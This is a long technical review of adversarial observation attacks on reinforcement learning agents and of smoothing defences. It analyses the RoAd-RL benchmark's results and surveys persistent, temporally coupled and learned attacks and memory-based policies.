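Averaging is less effective against perturbations that are positively correlated from step to step. A three-step average shrinks independent perturbations to 58 per cent of their typical size, but it shrinks perturbations with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring steps only to 91 per cent. Mohan and colleagues interpret the SAC result as a sign that averaging "can partially suppress correlated adversarial perturbations". If the filter helped by shrinking the perturbations, however, it did so because they varied from step to step.

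Under PGD, the unfiltered SAC lander lost 0.410 of its normal return and the filtered one lost 0.248, or 60 per cent as much. In the other four cases where averaging helped a lander, the filtered agent still lost 82 to 94 per cent as much as the unfiltered one. If losses were proportional to the size of the perturbation and the lag did no harm, this would suggest that successive perturbations were nearly independent for PGD on SAC and strongly correlated in the other cases. Neither assumption is safe; for example, a small perturbation may have no effect until it reaches a threshold. Still, the pattern suggests that correlation explains why smoothing usually helped so little, but does not explain the one case where it helped a lot.

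PGD perturbations may have varied more because of how the attack begins. The package documentation by Mohan and colleagues lists a random start as an option for PGD. This option starts each search from a different point near the true observation, and some of that randomness can remain in the final perturbation. PGD also tunes each perturbation to the newest observation, while the filtered policy acts on a blend of three, so a direction that works well at the newest observation may work less well at the blend. Recording the perturbations, which the benchmark's code already generates, would show how much they vary.

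A similar detail may explain why FGSM hardly affected the SAC lander (0.967) while PGD and JSMA had larger effects (0.590 and 0.802). Mohan and colleagues do not define the loss that their attacks on SAC increase. One natural choice is the distance between the policy's action and the action it would take on the true observation. That distance and its gradient are both zero at the true observation, so FGSM would have no gradient to follow. PGD can avoid this problem by starting from a randomly perturbed observation, and JSMA uses the derivatives of the network's outputs instead of a loss. If this guess is right, we can learn little about either the agent or the filter from the FGSM score for the SAC lander.

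The attacks on SAC may also have had unequal limits. Mohan and colleagues write that they limit perturbations of continuous policies in the ℓ2 norm, but the package documentation lists only the ℓ∞ norm for JSMA. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 would allow JSMA to change two entries by 0.05 each, giving an ℓ2 length of 0.071, which is 41 per cent above an ℓ2 limit of 0.05. They also describe JSMA as the weakest attack on LunarLander, which is true for the DQN, but JSMA did far more damage to SAC than FGSM did.

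A median cannot shrink perturbations that always have size ε, and the DQN lander results were much as this predicts. Of the scores under FGSM and PGD, the median raised one by only 0.001 and lowered the other by the same amount. Across all 18 cases, the mean scored higher in 9 and the median in 6, but the median's longer lag may account for part of that difference.

Because RoAd-RL's attacks ignore the filter, the gain of 0.162 applies only to an attacker who doesn't know that the agent averages its observations.

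### PPO and the highway DQN

Nine of the 18 comparisons involve agents whose scores are of little use for judging smoothing. The PPO lander performed poorly even without an attack, and Mohan and colleagues describe it in a table note as operating near a random baseline. All three attacks appeared to improve it, with undefended scores between 1.282 and 1.471. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because small perturbations can act as noise that occasionally helps a weak policy.

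Dividing by a small clean return also inflates every difference between scores. Assuming again that the DQN lander's clean return was near 273, its returns with two other defences, outlier clipping and an adversarial detector, were roughly −130 and −550. The PPO lander's normalised scores with these defences were about −16.6 and −11.7. If its actual returns were similar to the DQN's, its clean return was only about 8 to 47 points. The seemingly large loss of 0.457 from averaging under FGSM would then be about 4 to 21 points per landing.

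The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. This suggests it takes the same action whatever it observes, since such an agent would drive identically in every configuration if the starting situations were identical.

The PPO agent's training reward fits this explanation. The highway source code published by the Farama Foundation computes a reward from speed, lane and collisions, then rescales it so that a collision at low speed in the leftmost lane gives 0 and full speed in the rightmost lane gives 1. A car that avoids collisions and never exceeds 20 metres per second earns 0.67 per decision in the leftmost lane and 0.73 in the rightmost. Over 40 decisions, this comes to 28.0 points when averaged across the four lanes, close to the PPO agent's best training reward of 28.1. The agent may have learned to slow down and stay in its lane, although a mix of faster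 driving and crashes could produce the same average.

The highway DQN is a less extreme case. Its best mean training reward was 19.1, whereas any episode without a collision earns at least 26.7 under the default settings, so the agent must have crashed often even in its best stretch of training. It also seems to make little use of its observations. With the adversarial detector, which replaces suspicious observations with older ones, it scored 0.979 under all three attacks. The simplest explanation for three identical scores is that the detector kept almost all the perturbed observations from the policy, perhaps by supplying one old observation over and over, and that the agent could still earn 98 per cent of its usual return without current observations.

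On the highway, averaging observations adds lag and blends separate vehicles together, which should harm a driver that relies closely on its observations. But the agent tested drives almost as well when observations are stale or missing, so its results cannot show whether averaging does this harm.

The same research group's earlier highway DQN was far more vulnerable. In the 2025 ensemble study by Mohan and colleagues, FGSM cut that agent's mean reward to 19 per cent of its normal level and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. In RoAd-RL, the highway DQN kept 97 per cent of its normal mean reward under FGSM. Both agents used Stable Baselines3 and took 25 numbers as input, so the difference probably lies in the attack budget, the settings or the quality of the agent. Testing a moving average on the 2025 agent would have been much more informative.

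### Noise, quantisation, clipping and detection

The benchmark's other defences help identify what makes a filter harmful. The following table gives the average score over the three attacks for each agent except the two PPO agents.

| Defence | LunarLander DQN | LunarLander SAC | Highway DQN | Highway SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.986 | 1.003 |
| Moving average | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.983 | 0.539 |
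| Median | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.974 | 0.542 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.782 | 0.682 | 0.983 | 1.002 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.469 | 0.339 | 0.927 | 0.983 |
| Outlier clipping | −0.473 | −0.853 | 0.985 | 0.311 |
| Adversarial detector | −2.021 | −0.668 | 0.979 | 0.163 |

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made both landers perform worse. The noise is about as large as some of the errors caused by the lag of a three-step average, yet averaging did no net harm to either lander. This suggests that the landers tolerate slightly late readings better than jittery ones, and so are suited to a filter that removes jitter but adds lag.

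*Feature squeezing* rounds each number to one of a few levels to try to erase small perturbations. With 4 bits there are 16 levels. If these span the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring levels are 0.133 apart, so rounding can distort a reading by up to 0.067, which is more than the attack can at its largest budget. Mohan and colleagues suggest that the method may suit images better than compact flight readings.

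Outlier clipping limits any reading that lies more than four *median absolute deviations* from its recent values. This measure of spread is the median distance of the readings from their own median. While a lander is in the air, its leg-contact readings are always 0, so their spread is also 0. When a leg touches down, the filter may treat the change to 1 as an outlier and suppress it. Mohan and colleagues do not report whether this happened, but if it did, the policy would not detect the landing. The package documentation instead gives the limit in standard deviations, which would have the same weakness.

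The adversarial detector was worse still on the DQN lander. Its scores of −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 barely vary with the attack, which again suggests that the policy was acting on old observations for much of the flight. A craft that keeps responding to one outdated reading will soon fire the wrong engine. A moving average is less disruptive than these alternatives because it always includes the newest reading and drops any bad one after three steps.

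### The loss on the highway with SAC

The highway SAC agent produced the most worrying result for smoothing. No attack lowered its score, but the moving average reduced it to between 0.530 and 0.547. The similarity of the three scores suggests that the filter itself caused the loss. A filtered run without an attack would confirm this, but the published table does not include one.

The two smoothers, the outlier clipper and the detector all harmed this agent, and all four use earlier observations. Noise and feature squeezing treat each observation separately and did little or no harm. Mohan and colleagues also attribute such harm to distortions from "stateful defenses", especially for agents with continuous actions.

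Direct control of the steering wheel may be part of the reason. In the usual discrete-action set-up, described in the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, an agent chooses among five commands, such as changing lane or speeding up, and built-in controllers carry them out. Those controllers work from the simulator's true state, so a filter on the agent's observations cannot destabilise them. An agent with continuous actions sets the throttle and steering angle itself. If its observations arrive late, it corrects its course late and may start to weave.

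A rough calculation suggests that the margin for stable steering could be small. At 25 metres per second, a car five metres long that turns its wheels by 1 degree changes its heading by about 5 degrees per second, or 1 degree per decision if the agent acts five times per second. A policy that steers one degree for each degree of heading error therefore has a gain of 1. At that gain, the swings in the simple feedback loop with averaged observations die out with a window of three and grow with a window of five. Real steering is harder to stabilise, because the car's sideways position responds to its heading with a further delay.

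The reward rules would magnify any loss of control. According to the highway source code, a car earns nothing while off the road, but the episode continues by default. A car that leaves the road halfway through an episode and stays off loses half its possible return. A DQN agent with the usual five commands avoids this risk because the simulator ignores commands to change lane beyond the edge of the road.

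But the feature squeezing result is evidence against this explanation. With 16 levels from −1 to 1 and the default scaling, the policy would receive the car's sideways position in steps of 2.1 metres and its sideways speed in steps of 10.7 metres per second. An agent that depends on precise steering should fail with such coarse readings, but this one kept 98 per cent of its return. Either the quantiser used a finer scale, or the agent depends less on precise steering than the explanation requires. The designers could even have switched steering off, because the environment has an option for the agent to control only the throttle.

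The agent's best training reward, 163.5, suggests an unusual set-up. If rewards are scaled to between 0 and 1, reaching that total takes at least 164 decisions, but the Farama Foundation's default configuration has only 40. Without scaling, the default reward is at most 0.5 per decision, so it would take at least 327. One plausible set-up is 40 seconds of driving at five decisions per second, with a mean reward of 0.82 per decision. The three-step average would then lag by 0.2 seconds instead of one second.

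The package has separate highway training scripts for DQN, PPO and SAC, so the settings could easily differ between them, but its documentation does not list those settings. The ensemble study also seems to have departed from the defaults. It reports a mean reward of 30.63 with a standard deviation of 20.99, but returns between 0 and 40 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 17. The highway SAC agent may therefore have been tested on a different driving task from the other two.

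A software fault could also be the cause. If the memory-based defences kept observations from the previous episode, or mishandled the five-by-five highway array, all four could fail together. Such a fault would barely change the other two highway agents' returns, which depend very little on observations. An array-handling fault wouldn't show up in the landers' results either, because each of their observations is a list of eight numbers.

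A few short runs could distinguish between these explanations. A moving average with w = 1 leaves every observation unchanged, so any loss with that setting would point to a fault in the code. Giving the agent the previous observation, without averaging, would test the effect of delay alone. Logging collisions and time off the road would show how the agent loses reward. Until someone runs such tests, the results suggest only that adding a filter to a working policy can halve its return, for reasons still uncertain.

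Neither the learning algorithm nor the environment alone determines whether smoothing helps. SAC benefited from it in one environment and did worse with it in the other, and the DQN and SAC agents on the highway responded very differently. How often the agent acts and how directly it controls the vehicle are probably better guides to whether the defence will transfer, but the benchmark did not vary either of them separately.

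### Tests outside RoAd-RL

No other published experiment appears to test a fixed moving average of observations against gradient attacks on a reinforcement learning agent. The defence therefore has no direct results on Atari games, where the observations are images, or on the walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for continuous control.

The ensemble tested by Mohan and colleagues averaged three corrected copies of a single observation, so it had no lag. In a second task, in which a car merges into traffic, FGSM reduced the mean reward from 11.93 to 2.90. The ensemble restored it to 11.49 and cut the collision rate from 0.69 to 0.02. An agent's return can therefore recover almost completely without retraining, but these results don't establish that averaging over time would achieve this.

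The group's other recent study, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), does not include a defence. It measures how attacks affect three models that predict a car's path over the next 20 steps. The models ran on live data in a test vehicle but did not control it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, FGSM increased the error at the end of the predicted path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres, and PGD by up to nearly 8 metres.

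PGD was thus clearly the stronger attack in that study, unlike on the DQN lander. Step size may partly explain the difference. Mohan and colleagues used ten steps of 0.01 in the vehicle, enough to cover the perturbation budget twice, whereas the ten default steps in RoAd-RL cover it only once. The benchmark's PGD scores, with or without smoothing, may therefore underestimate what a well-tuned PGD attack can do.

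The vehicle set-up would also suit a test of smoothing. Because the predictions do not steer the car, researchers could measure how much of a perturbation the filter removes without the complications of feedback. The models receive a list of the ten nearest road users in order of distance, so researchers would still have to deal with vehicles changing places in it.

For agents that act on images, the nearest equivalent is the spatial median filter tested by He and colleagues, which blurs each frame separately. It protected the agents better than adversarial training did, but the attack still reduced their performance. Lin and colleagues tested their 2017 frame-prediction defence on five Atari games, against attacks of limited duration. The duration matters for any defence that relies on past observations, because an attack that lasts long enough corrupts those too.

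Results under random noise are more encouraging. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) added a filter to a trained fluid-flow controller with noisy sensors. At each step, the filter predicts the sensor values from its previous estimate and the controller's last action. It then combines this prediction with the new measurement, giving the measurement a weight of one tenth. The controller needed no retraining.

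Over eight test runs, the filtered controller had a mean cost (lower is better) of 74.92, compared with 71.93 for a controller trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The difference of 2.99 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.09 to 7.08, within the 10 per cent margin that the researchers had set in advance. An exponential average that gave new measurements the same weight as the flow filter does would lag nine steps behind a steady change. The flow filter can avoid most of that lag because it predicts the movement. But the noise in these runs was random, and an attacker's perturbations may not average out.

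Extending the direct tests would take little new software. The RoAd-RL package already supports Atari games with DQN and lists BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, for all three algorithms. It also includes the moving average, with an adjustable window.

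## Attacks that persist or change slowly over time

The attacks in RoAd-RL were not designed to account for the smoothing filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can keep shifting the observations in the same direction, because averaging does not reduce a constant shift. A fair test of smoothing therefore has to include attackers who plan for the filter, or whose perturbations happen to last long enough to fill its averaging window.

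### Why planning one step at a time is not enough

With a window of w observations, the newest perturbation has a weight of only 1/w in the policy's input. It shifts every input until it leaves the window w steps later, but an attacker who plans one step at a time considers only the first of these inputs.

The simplified lander from earlier fires its engine when −2h − 3v is positive. FGSM adds ε to both readings when the engine should fire and subtracts ε from both when it should stay off. In the following table, the three-step window begins full of −ε perturbations, and the engine should start firing at step 4. The planned attack changes sign two steps before then.

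| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | off | off | off | fire | fire | fire |
| FGSM | −ε | −ε | −ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| FGSM after averaging | −ε | −ε | −ε | −ε/3 | +ε/3 | +ε |
| Planned attack | −ε | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε | +ε |
| Planned attack after averaging | −ε | −ε/3 | +ε/3 | +ε | +ε | +ε |

At step 4, FGSM's older perturbations still outweigh its new one. With ε = 0.05, the average shift of −ε/3 raises the score by 0.083, so the attack makes the engine more likely to fire when the attacker wants it off. The planned attack lowers the score by the full 0.25, but this requires giving up most of its effect at steps 2 and 3, when an unnecessary burst of thrust would have done the lander little harm.

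Including the filter in FGSM's gradient calculation would not solve the attacker's problem. The filter divides the gradient by w, which doesn't change its signs, and FGSM uses only the signs under an ℓ∞ budget. In a real network, the gradient would also be calculated at a different point, the averaged observation, but the attack would still be optimised only one step ahead.

### The filter's buffer as part of the state

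An attacker can learn to plan ahead by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, start from a result about agents whose policy is fixed and uses only the current observation. From the attacker's side, such an agent is simply part of the environment. The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the next state s′ follows with probability

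p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is the worst possible attacker for that agent.

A smoothed agent also uses past observations, so the true state s alone no longer determines how it will respond. Adding the filter's buffer to the state restores the argument. Let

zₜ = (sₜ, the last w − 1 perturbed observations)

A fixed policy with a moving average in front of it is a fixed policy on an enlarged state z, which consists of the true state and the filter's buffer. At each step, the attacker picks a perturbed observation within ε of the true one. The filter averages it with the observations in the buffer, the policy samples an action based on that average, and the environment moves to its next state. The perturbed observation then replaces the oldest one in the buffer. The probabilities for the next z depend only on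 the current z and the attacker's choice, so the attacker again faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

For LunarLander with w = 3, the enlarged state has 24 numbers, made up of eight current readings and eight from each of two past observations. An exponential average needs only 16 because it stores one running value per reading. The attacker can easily track the buffer because it produced the perturbed observations itself. The argument also applies to the median and any other filter with a limited memory.

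An optimal attacker exists under mild conditions, but reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximation to it. The agent's true worst-case return can therefore be lower than its return against the trained attacker, and a poorly trained attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is.

### How much simpler attacks understate the damage

Zhang and colleagues trained attackers with PPO on four simulated walking, hopping and running tasks, and compared them with five earlier attacks. The table below gives mean returns over 50 episodes for undefended PPO agents. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack picks the perturbation that changes the current action most, while Robust Sarsa uses a separately trained estimate of each action's long-run value.

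| Task | ε (ℓ∞) | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent kept about a quarter of its return under the MAD attack, but the learned attacker made it run backwards, for a return of −660. Both attackers had the same budget at every step, so the difference comes from how they used it.

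Testing with simple attacks can be even more misleading when an agent has a defence. On Ant, an agent trained to keep its actions stable under perturbation scored 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under MAD. The learned attacker reduced its score to 2,511, so testing with MAD alone would have missed the agent's vulnerability.

Memory alone did not protect agents either. Zhang and colleagues also attacked PPO agents whose recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. On HalfCheetah, the strongest of six attacks cut such an agent's return from 5,609 to −886 when the agent had no special training against attacks.

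The method needs many runs of the agent but no access to the policy's gradients, so it would work unchanged on an agent with a filter. To plan well, however, the attacker would need the buffer or a memory of its own. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a moving average. The test would involve training one attacker against the filtered agent and another against the unfiltered one, then comparing the two returns. To limit the role of luck, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting in their comparison of defences and reported the one with median robustness.

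### One perturbation for every observation

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that the attacker adds to every observation. The attacker computes it in advance and does no planning during the episode. It is the worst case for a moving average, which passes the pattern on unchanged once the window is full.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) computed such patterns from one recorded episode and tested them on DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is another policy-training algorithm) in three Atari games. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 completely destroyed performance in every case except PPO on Freeway. Random noise of the same size had little effect. Adding a stored pattern took about 0.03 milliseconds per input, compared with one to two milliseconds to compute a new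 FGSM perturbation.

One tested version of the attack adds the same pattern to every frame, and the other uses four patterns, one for each frame in the four-frame stack that the policy receives. A filter that averages individual frames before stacking would blend the four patterns and might weaken them, but it would not affect the single pattern. Averaging whole stacks would leave both versions unchanged.

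Fixed patterns also work on tasks with few inputs. On Walker2d, which has 17 inputs, a universal perturbation reduced a PPO agent's return more than FGSM did when ε was 0.12 or higher. FGSM remained stronger on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with many more joints. In the simplified lander, adding 0.05 to both readings at every step stops the engine from firing until the true score exceeds 0.25. The craft therefore brakes late on every descent, and a moving average cannot prevent this. A fixed offset delays braking as effectively as FGSM, although FGSM can also make the engine fire unnecessarily.

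Defences that rely on past observations are particularly vulnerable to universal perturbations, which corrupt all of those observations in the same way. Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 frame-prediction defence of Lin, Liu and colleagues, which replaces a suspicious frame with one predicted from earlier frames. The following table gives the DQN agent's scores in Pong, which can range from −21 (worst) to 21 (best).

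| Attack | No defence, ε = 0.01 | Prediction, ε = 0.01 | No defence, ε = 0.05 | Prediction, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | −20.5 | 21.0 |
| Same pattern on every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 | −20.0 | −14.1 |
| Four patterns, one per frame | −21.0 | 0.7 | −20.6 | 7.6 |

The defence restored a perfect score against FGSM but not against either universal attack, probably because a pattern present in all the earlier frames carries over into the prediction. The defence worked better in Freeway, where the agent scored 25.8 under the single pattern at ε = 0.01, compared with 4.0 without the defence and 32.0 with the defence but no attack.

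Anyone testing a smoothing filter could add a fixed offset to the set of attacks with almost no extra effort. If the filtered agent loses as much reward under the offset as the unfiltered one, its better score against FGSM is weak evidence of robustness to attackers who know about the filter.

### Temporally coupled perturbations

Between a constant push and one that changes freely lies the *temporally coupled perturbation*, defined by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. It must satisfy two limits at every step:

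‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε  and  ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

One constraint limits each perturbation to size ε, the usual budget, and a second limits the change in the perturbation from one step to the next to ε̄. Liang and colleagues argue that real disturbances also change gradually, since wind that blows from one side now will probably still do so a moment later. The second constraint has no effect if ε̄ is 2ε or more, because two perturbations of size ε can never differ by more than 2ε.

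A moving average removes little of a perturbation that changes slowly compared with the length of its window. The coupling limit makes this precise. The perturbation from k steps ago differs from the newest one by at most kε̄, so the averaged perturbation differs from the newest by at most

(ε̄/w) · (0 + 1 + … + (w − 1)) = ε̄(w − 1)/2

Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄, the limit on how much the perturbation can change between consecutive steps, to ε/5. When the latest perturbation has size ε, a three-step average therefore retains at least 80 per cent of it, and a five-step average at least 60 per cent. If the attacker keeps the perturbation constant for the whole window, averaging does not reduce it at all.

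Even if an attacker changes direction as fast as possible, the filter's averaged perturbation can change by at most 2ε/w per step, so it always satisfies the definition's coupling limit with ε̄ = 2ε/w.

| Window | Largest change per step after averaging | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67ε | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40ε | 2 |
| 10 | 0.20ε | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.10ε | 9.5 |

A window of 10 thus imposes the limit of ε/5 that Liang and colleagues usually chose. However, a moving average cannot produce every sequence that satisfies the limit. With w = 3, for example, the sequence ε, ε/3, ε stays within the limit of 2ε/3 per step. But for the average to fall from ε to ε/3, the newest perturbation must be −ε. That perturbation stays in the window for two more steps, so the average cannot return to ε on the next step.

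A coupled attacker who acts directly on the policy's input is therefore at least as powerful as an attacker whose perturbations pass through the corresponding filter. This helps a designer combine defences, because a policy that withstands every coupled perturbation with ε̄ = 2ε/w will also withstand any perturbation that remains after a moving average, provided that the policy tolerates the lag.

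### Whether a speed limit weakens the attacker

Smoothing offers real protection against an informed attacker only if slow perturbations do less harm than fast ones. Experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that slow perturbations are not always less harmful. Their training method, GRAD, builds up collections of agents and coupled attackers by repeatedly training a new agent against a mixture of the attackers, then a new attacker against a mixture of the agents. They compared GRAD with earlier robust training methods on five simulated robot tasks, training new attackers against each finished agent.

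Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest earlier method. One of the earlier methods was also trained against a coupled attacker. Another, WocaR-PPO, was trained only against perturbations that could change freely. Its agent kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

Liang and colleagues also tested a limit tied to the mean of the last ten perturbations instead of the latest one. GRAD again scored highest on all five tasks, by margins ranging from 5 per cent on HalfCheetah to 36 per cent on Humanoid. But training it took about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler tasks and 40 for the harder ones, whereas a moving average needs no training.

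When Liang and colleagues varied ε̄, the attack on WocaR-PPO worked well at ε̄ = 0.02 and became weaker as they relaxed the limit. The best possible attack would not weaken this way, because an attacker with a looser limit could still choose the slow perturbations. They suggest that a tighter limit leaves fewer options to search, so the learning algorithm finds a damaging sequence more easily. The attack also weakens as ε̄ approaches zero, because the perturbation can then hardly change.

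This result is discouraging for smoothing. The only restriction a moving average places on every attacker is a limit on how fast the perturbation can change, and here attackers under such a limit did more damage than attackers with more freedom. The evidence is indirect, since none of these agents had a filter and WocaR-PPO had trained against the faster kind of attack. But matching the usual limit of ε/5 would take a ten-step window, and its lag of 4.5 steps would be a serious drawback when attackers can exploit the restriction so well.

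### Slow and history-dependent attacks in 2026

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence. They compared their CIVA attack with five others on DreamerV3, an agent with a recurrent memory. In the following table, "change" is the perturbation's mean change per pixel between consecutive frames, apparently measured in brightness levels.

| Attack | Change, walking | Return lost, walking | Change, Pong | Return lost, Pong |
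|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVA | 0.65 | 26.1% | 0.39 | 85.7% |
| Fixed pattern | 0 | 23.3% | 0 | 14.3% |
| DAPGD (shifts the whole action distribution) | 12.3 | 18.8% | 17.2 | 9.5% |
| PA-AD (learned attacker) | 20.0 | 17.4% | 4.0 | 19.0% |
| Illusory (designed to avoid detection) | 11.0 | 16.5% | 9.6 | 23.8% |
| MAD | 9.1 | 1.8% | 4.4 | 66.7% |

On the walking task, the two attacks that changed least did the most damage. In Pong, CIVA was again the strongest, but the fixed pattern was among the weakest. A perturbation that adapts slowly can apparently keep the advantage of persistence without using one pattern for the whole game. Each figure averages only five episodes, so small differences between attacks mean little.

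CIVA smooths its own perturbations over time. When Wang and colleagues turned this smoothing off on the walking task, the perturbation changed nearly three times as fast, but the return lost rose only from 26.07 to 26.84 per cent. Smoothing therefore barely weakened the attack, and it would let the perturbation pass through a moving average nearly intact. By the same reasoning as for coupled perturbations, a three-step average would alter CIVA's perturbation on the walking task by at most 0.65 levels per pixel on average.

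Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extend coupled attacks to agents that must keep a separate safety cost low while they earn reward. Their coupling limit grows with every perturbation:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖δₜ₋₁‖

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. If the attacker always uses the full budget, the limit reaches 2ε after at most about 2/α steps and then no longer restricts anything. With α = 0.1, that takes 20 steps. For the rest of a long episode, the attacker can change direction freely, so a moving average may weaken this attack more than its name suggests.

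The results again show that a defence can fit one attack too closely. In a task where a ball-shaped robot must run between two safety boundaries, an agent trained against an attack designed to raise its cost had a mean cost of 4.58 under that attack and 29.32 under the coupled one. In a second task with the same robot, the cost was 8.58 under the first attack and 25.32 under the coupled one. In two tasks with a car, the cost hardly differed between the attacks. The coupled attacker also tried to reduce the reward, so coupling may not be the reason for the difference.

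Under the coupled attack, the agents that Xu and colleagues trained with their own method had costs of only 0.18 to 3.84. But in all four tasks, they also earned more reward than they did without an attack. With the car between two boundaries, the reward rose from 760 to 900 and the cost from 0 to 0.18. An attacker who wants low reward and high cost would have done better to leave the observations alone, so this attack was not the worst case. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the agents' cautious behaviour without an attack.

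He and colleagues also call their perturbations "time-correlated", but in a different sense. Their network uses earlier perturbations to produce the next one, and successive perturbations may still differ sharply. By default the history covers 5, 10 and 20 steps, which is enough for the network to learn how a three-step or five-step filter responds. In Pong, agents with adversarial training scored between 16 and 19 under FGSM, close to their normal level, but between −8 and −12 under the history-based attack. This attack was the strongest of seven in 8 of the 12 combinations of three defences and four learning algorithms.

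### Where smoothing still limits the attacker

Smoothing can still help despite these results, because many attackers cannot perturb every observation. It weakens brief and intermittent attacks as long as they leave clean readings in the window. If attackers don't know about the filter, many of their perturbations may cancel one another, which would explain the gain for the SAC lander in RoAd-RL.

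A moving average gives even a fully informed attacker no new options. The averaged perturbation never exceeds ε, so an attacker who perturbed the policy's input directly, after the averaging, could do everything that an attacker before the filter can. Any harm the filter itself adds must come from the lag and the distorted observations.

The filter hinders an informed attacker more when it is harder to predict which error will matter. The attacker must start w − 1 steps early to reach full strength on time, which is exactly twice the agent's lag. With a three-step window, this is 0.04 seconds in LunarLander, and a descending craft will almost certainly still be descending by then. In highway-v0, at the default rate of one decision per second, it is two seconds. The traffic may change completely in that time, but the agent's observations also lag by a full second. A window long enough to make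 the attacker guess therefore also forces the agent to act on old information.

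## Learned filters and policies with memory

A moving average weights every observation in its window equally, whatever the observation contains. An agent could make better use of earlier observations by using them to judge whether the newest one is plausible, and by combining them with past actions to predict the current state without the lag of averaging. Networks can learn to do both, but researchers have tested most learned filters only against random noise.

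### Why the best policy against a fixed attacker needs memory

An attacker facing a fixed policy must solve an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues also study the reverse case, in which the attacker follows a fixed rule and the agent learns. If the attacker shows the false observation ŝ with a probability ν(ŝ | s) that depends only on the true state s, the agent in effect has an unreliable sensor. Its problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which adds to the ordinary kind a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, here ν(ŝ | s).

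In a POMDP, several states can produce the same observation, so the best policy generally depends on the history of observations and actions.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid, in which an agent earns 1 point for reaching a target and loses 1 point each time it enters a trap. The attacker can shift the agent's reported position by one cell in any of four directions. The agent easily reaches the target without an attack, but the best attack on its policy makes it enter a trap repeatedly and never reach the target, so its total reward falls without limit. The policy is a lookup table, so the irregularities of neural networks did not cause the failure.

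Zhang and colleagues then kept this attacker fixed and used a POMDP solver to find a policy with memory, in the form of a controller with eight internal states. The controller can respond differently to the same reported position depending on what came before, and it collected almost the full reward despite the false positions. But the solver had access to the attacker's rule, and a new attacker trained against the controller might still defeat it.

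### Detecting a constant offset

Memory can also help against a constant offset, which a moving average cannot reduce. Suppose a lander descends at a steady velocity of −0.30, and the attacker adds 0.05 to the height and velocity readings at every step. The height offset cancels when the agent subtracts an old height reading from a new one. In LunarLander, the observed height changes by 0.0225 times the vertical velocity per step, so it falls by 0.0675 in ten steps. At the reported velocity of −0.25, it would fall by only 0.056. The agent can recover the true velocity of −0.30 by dividing the height change, −0.0675, by 10 · 0.0225.

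An attacker who expects this check can make the false readings agree by increasing the height offset by 0.0225 · 0.05 = 0.0011 per step. But the budget limits that offset to between −0.05 and +0.05. Crossing this range takes 89 steps, or 1.8 seconds, after which the attacker must give up either the false velocity or the agreement between the readings. By comparison, a three-step average forces the attacker to plan only two steps ahead.

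The check works because it uses the known relation between height and velocity. A network would have to learn such relations, and training on observations that are always correct does little to encourage this.

### LSTM agents trained with a learned attacker

POMDP solvers can handle only problems much smaller than the usual simulated-robot tasks. For these tasks, Zhang and colleagues used a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and discards. They trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps, so it could in principle use far more history than a three-step average.

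They combined the LSTM with *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). In each round, the attacker learns to reduce the current agent's return, and then the agent learns to cope with that attacker. The table gives each agent's mean return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. "Penalty" means a training penalty on how much the agent's action changes when its observations are perturbed within the attack budget, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020.

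| Training | Memory | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | None | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Ordinary PPO | LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Penalty | None | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| ATLA | None | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA | LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA and penalty | LSTM | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

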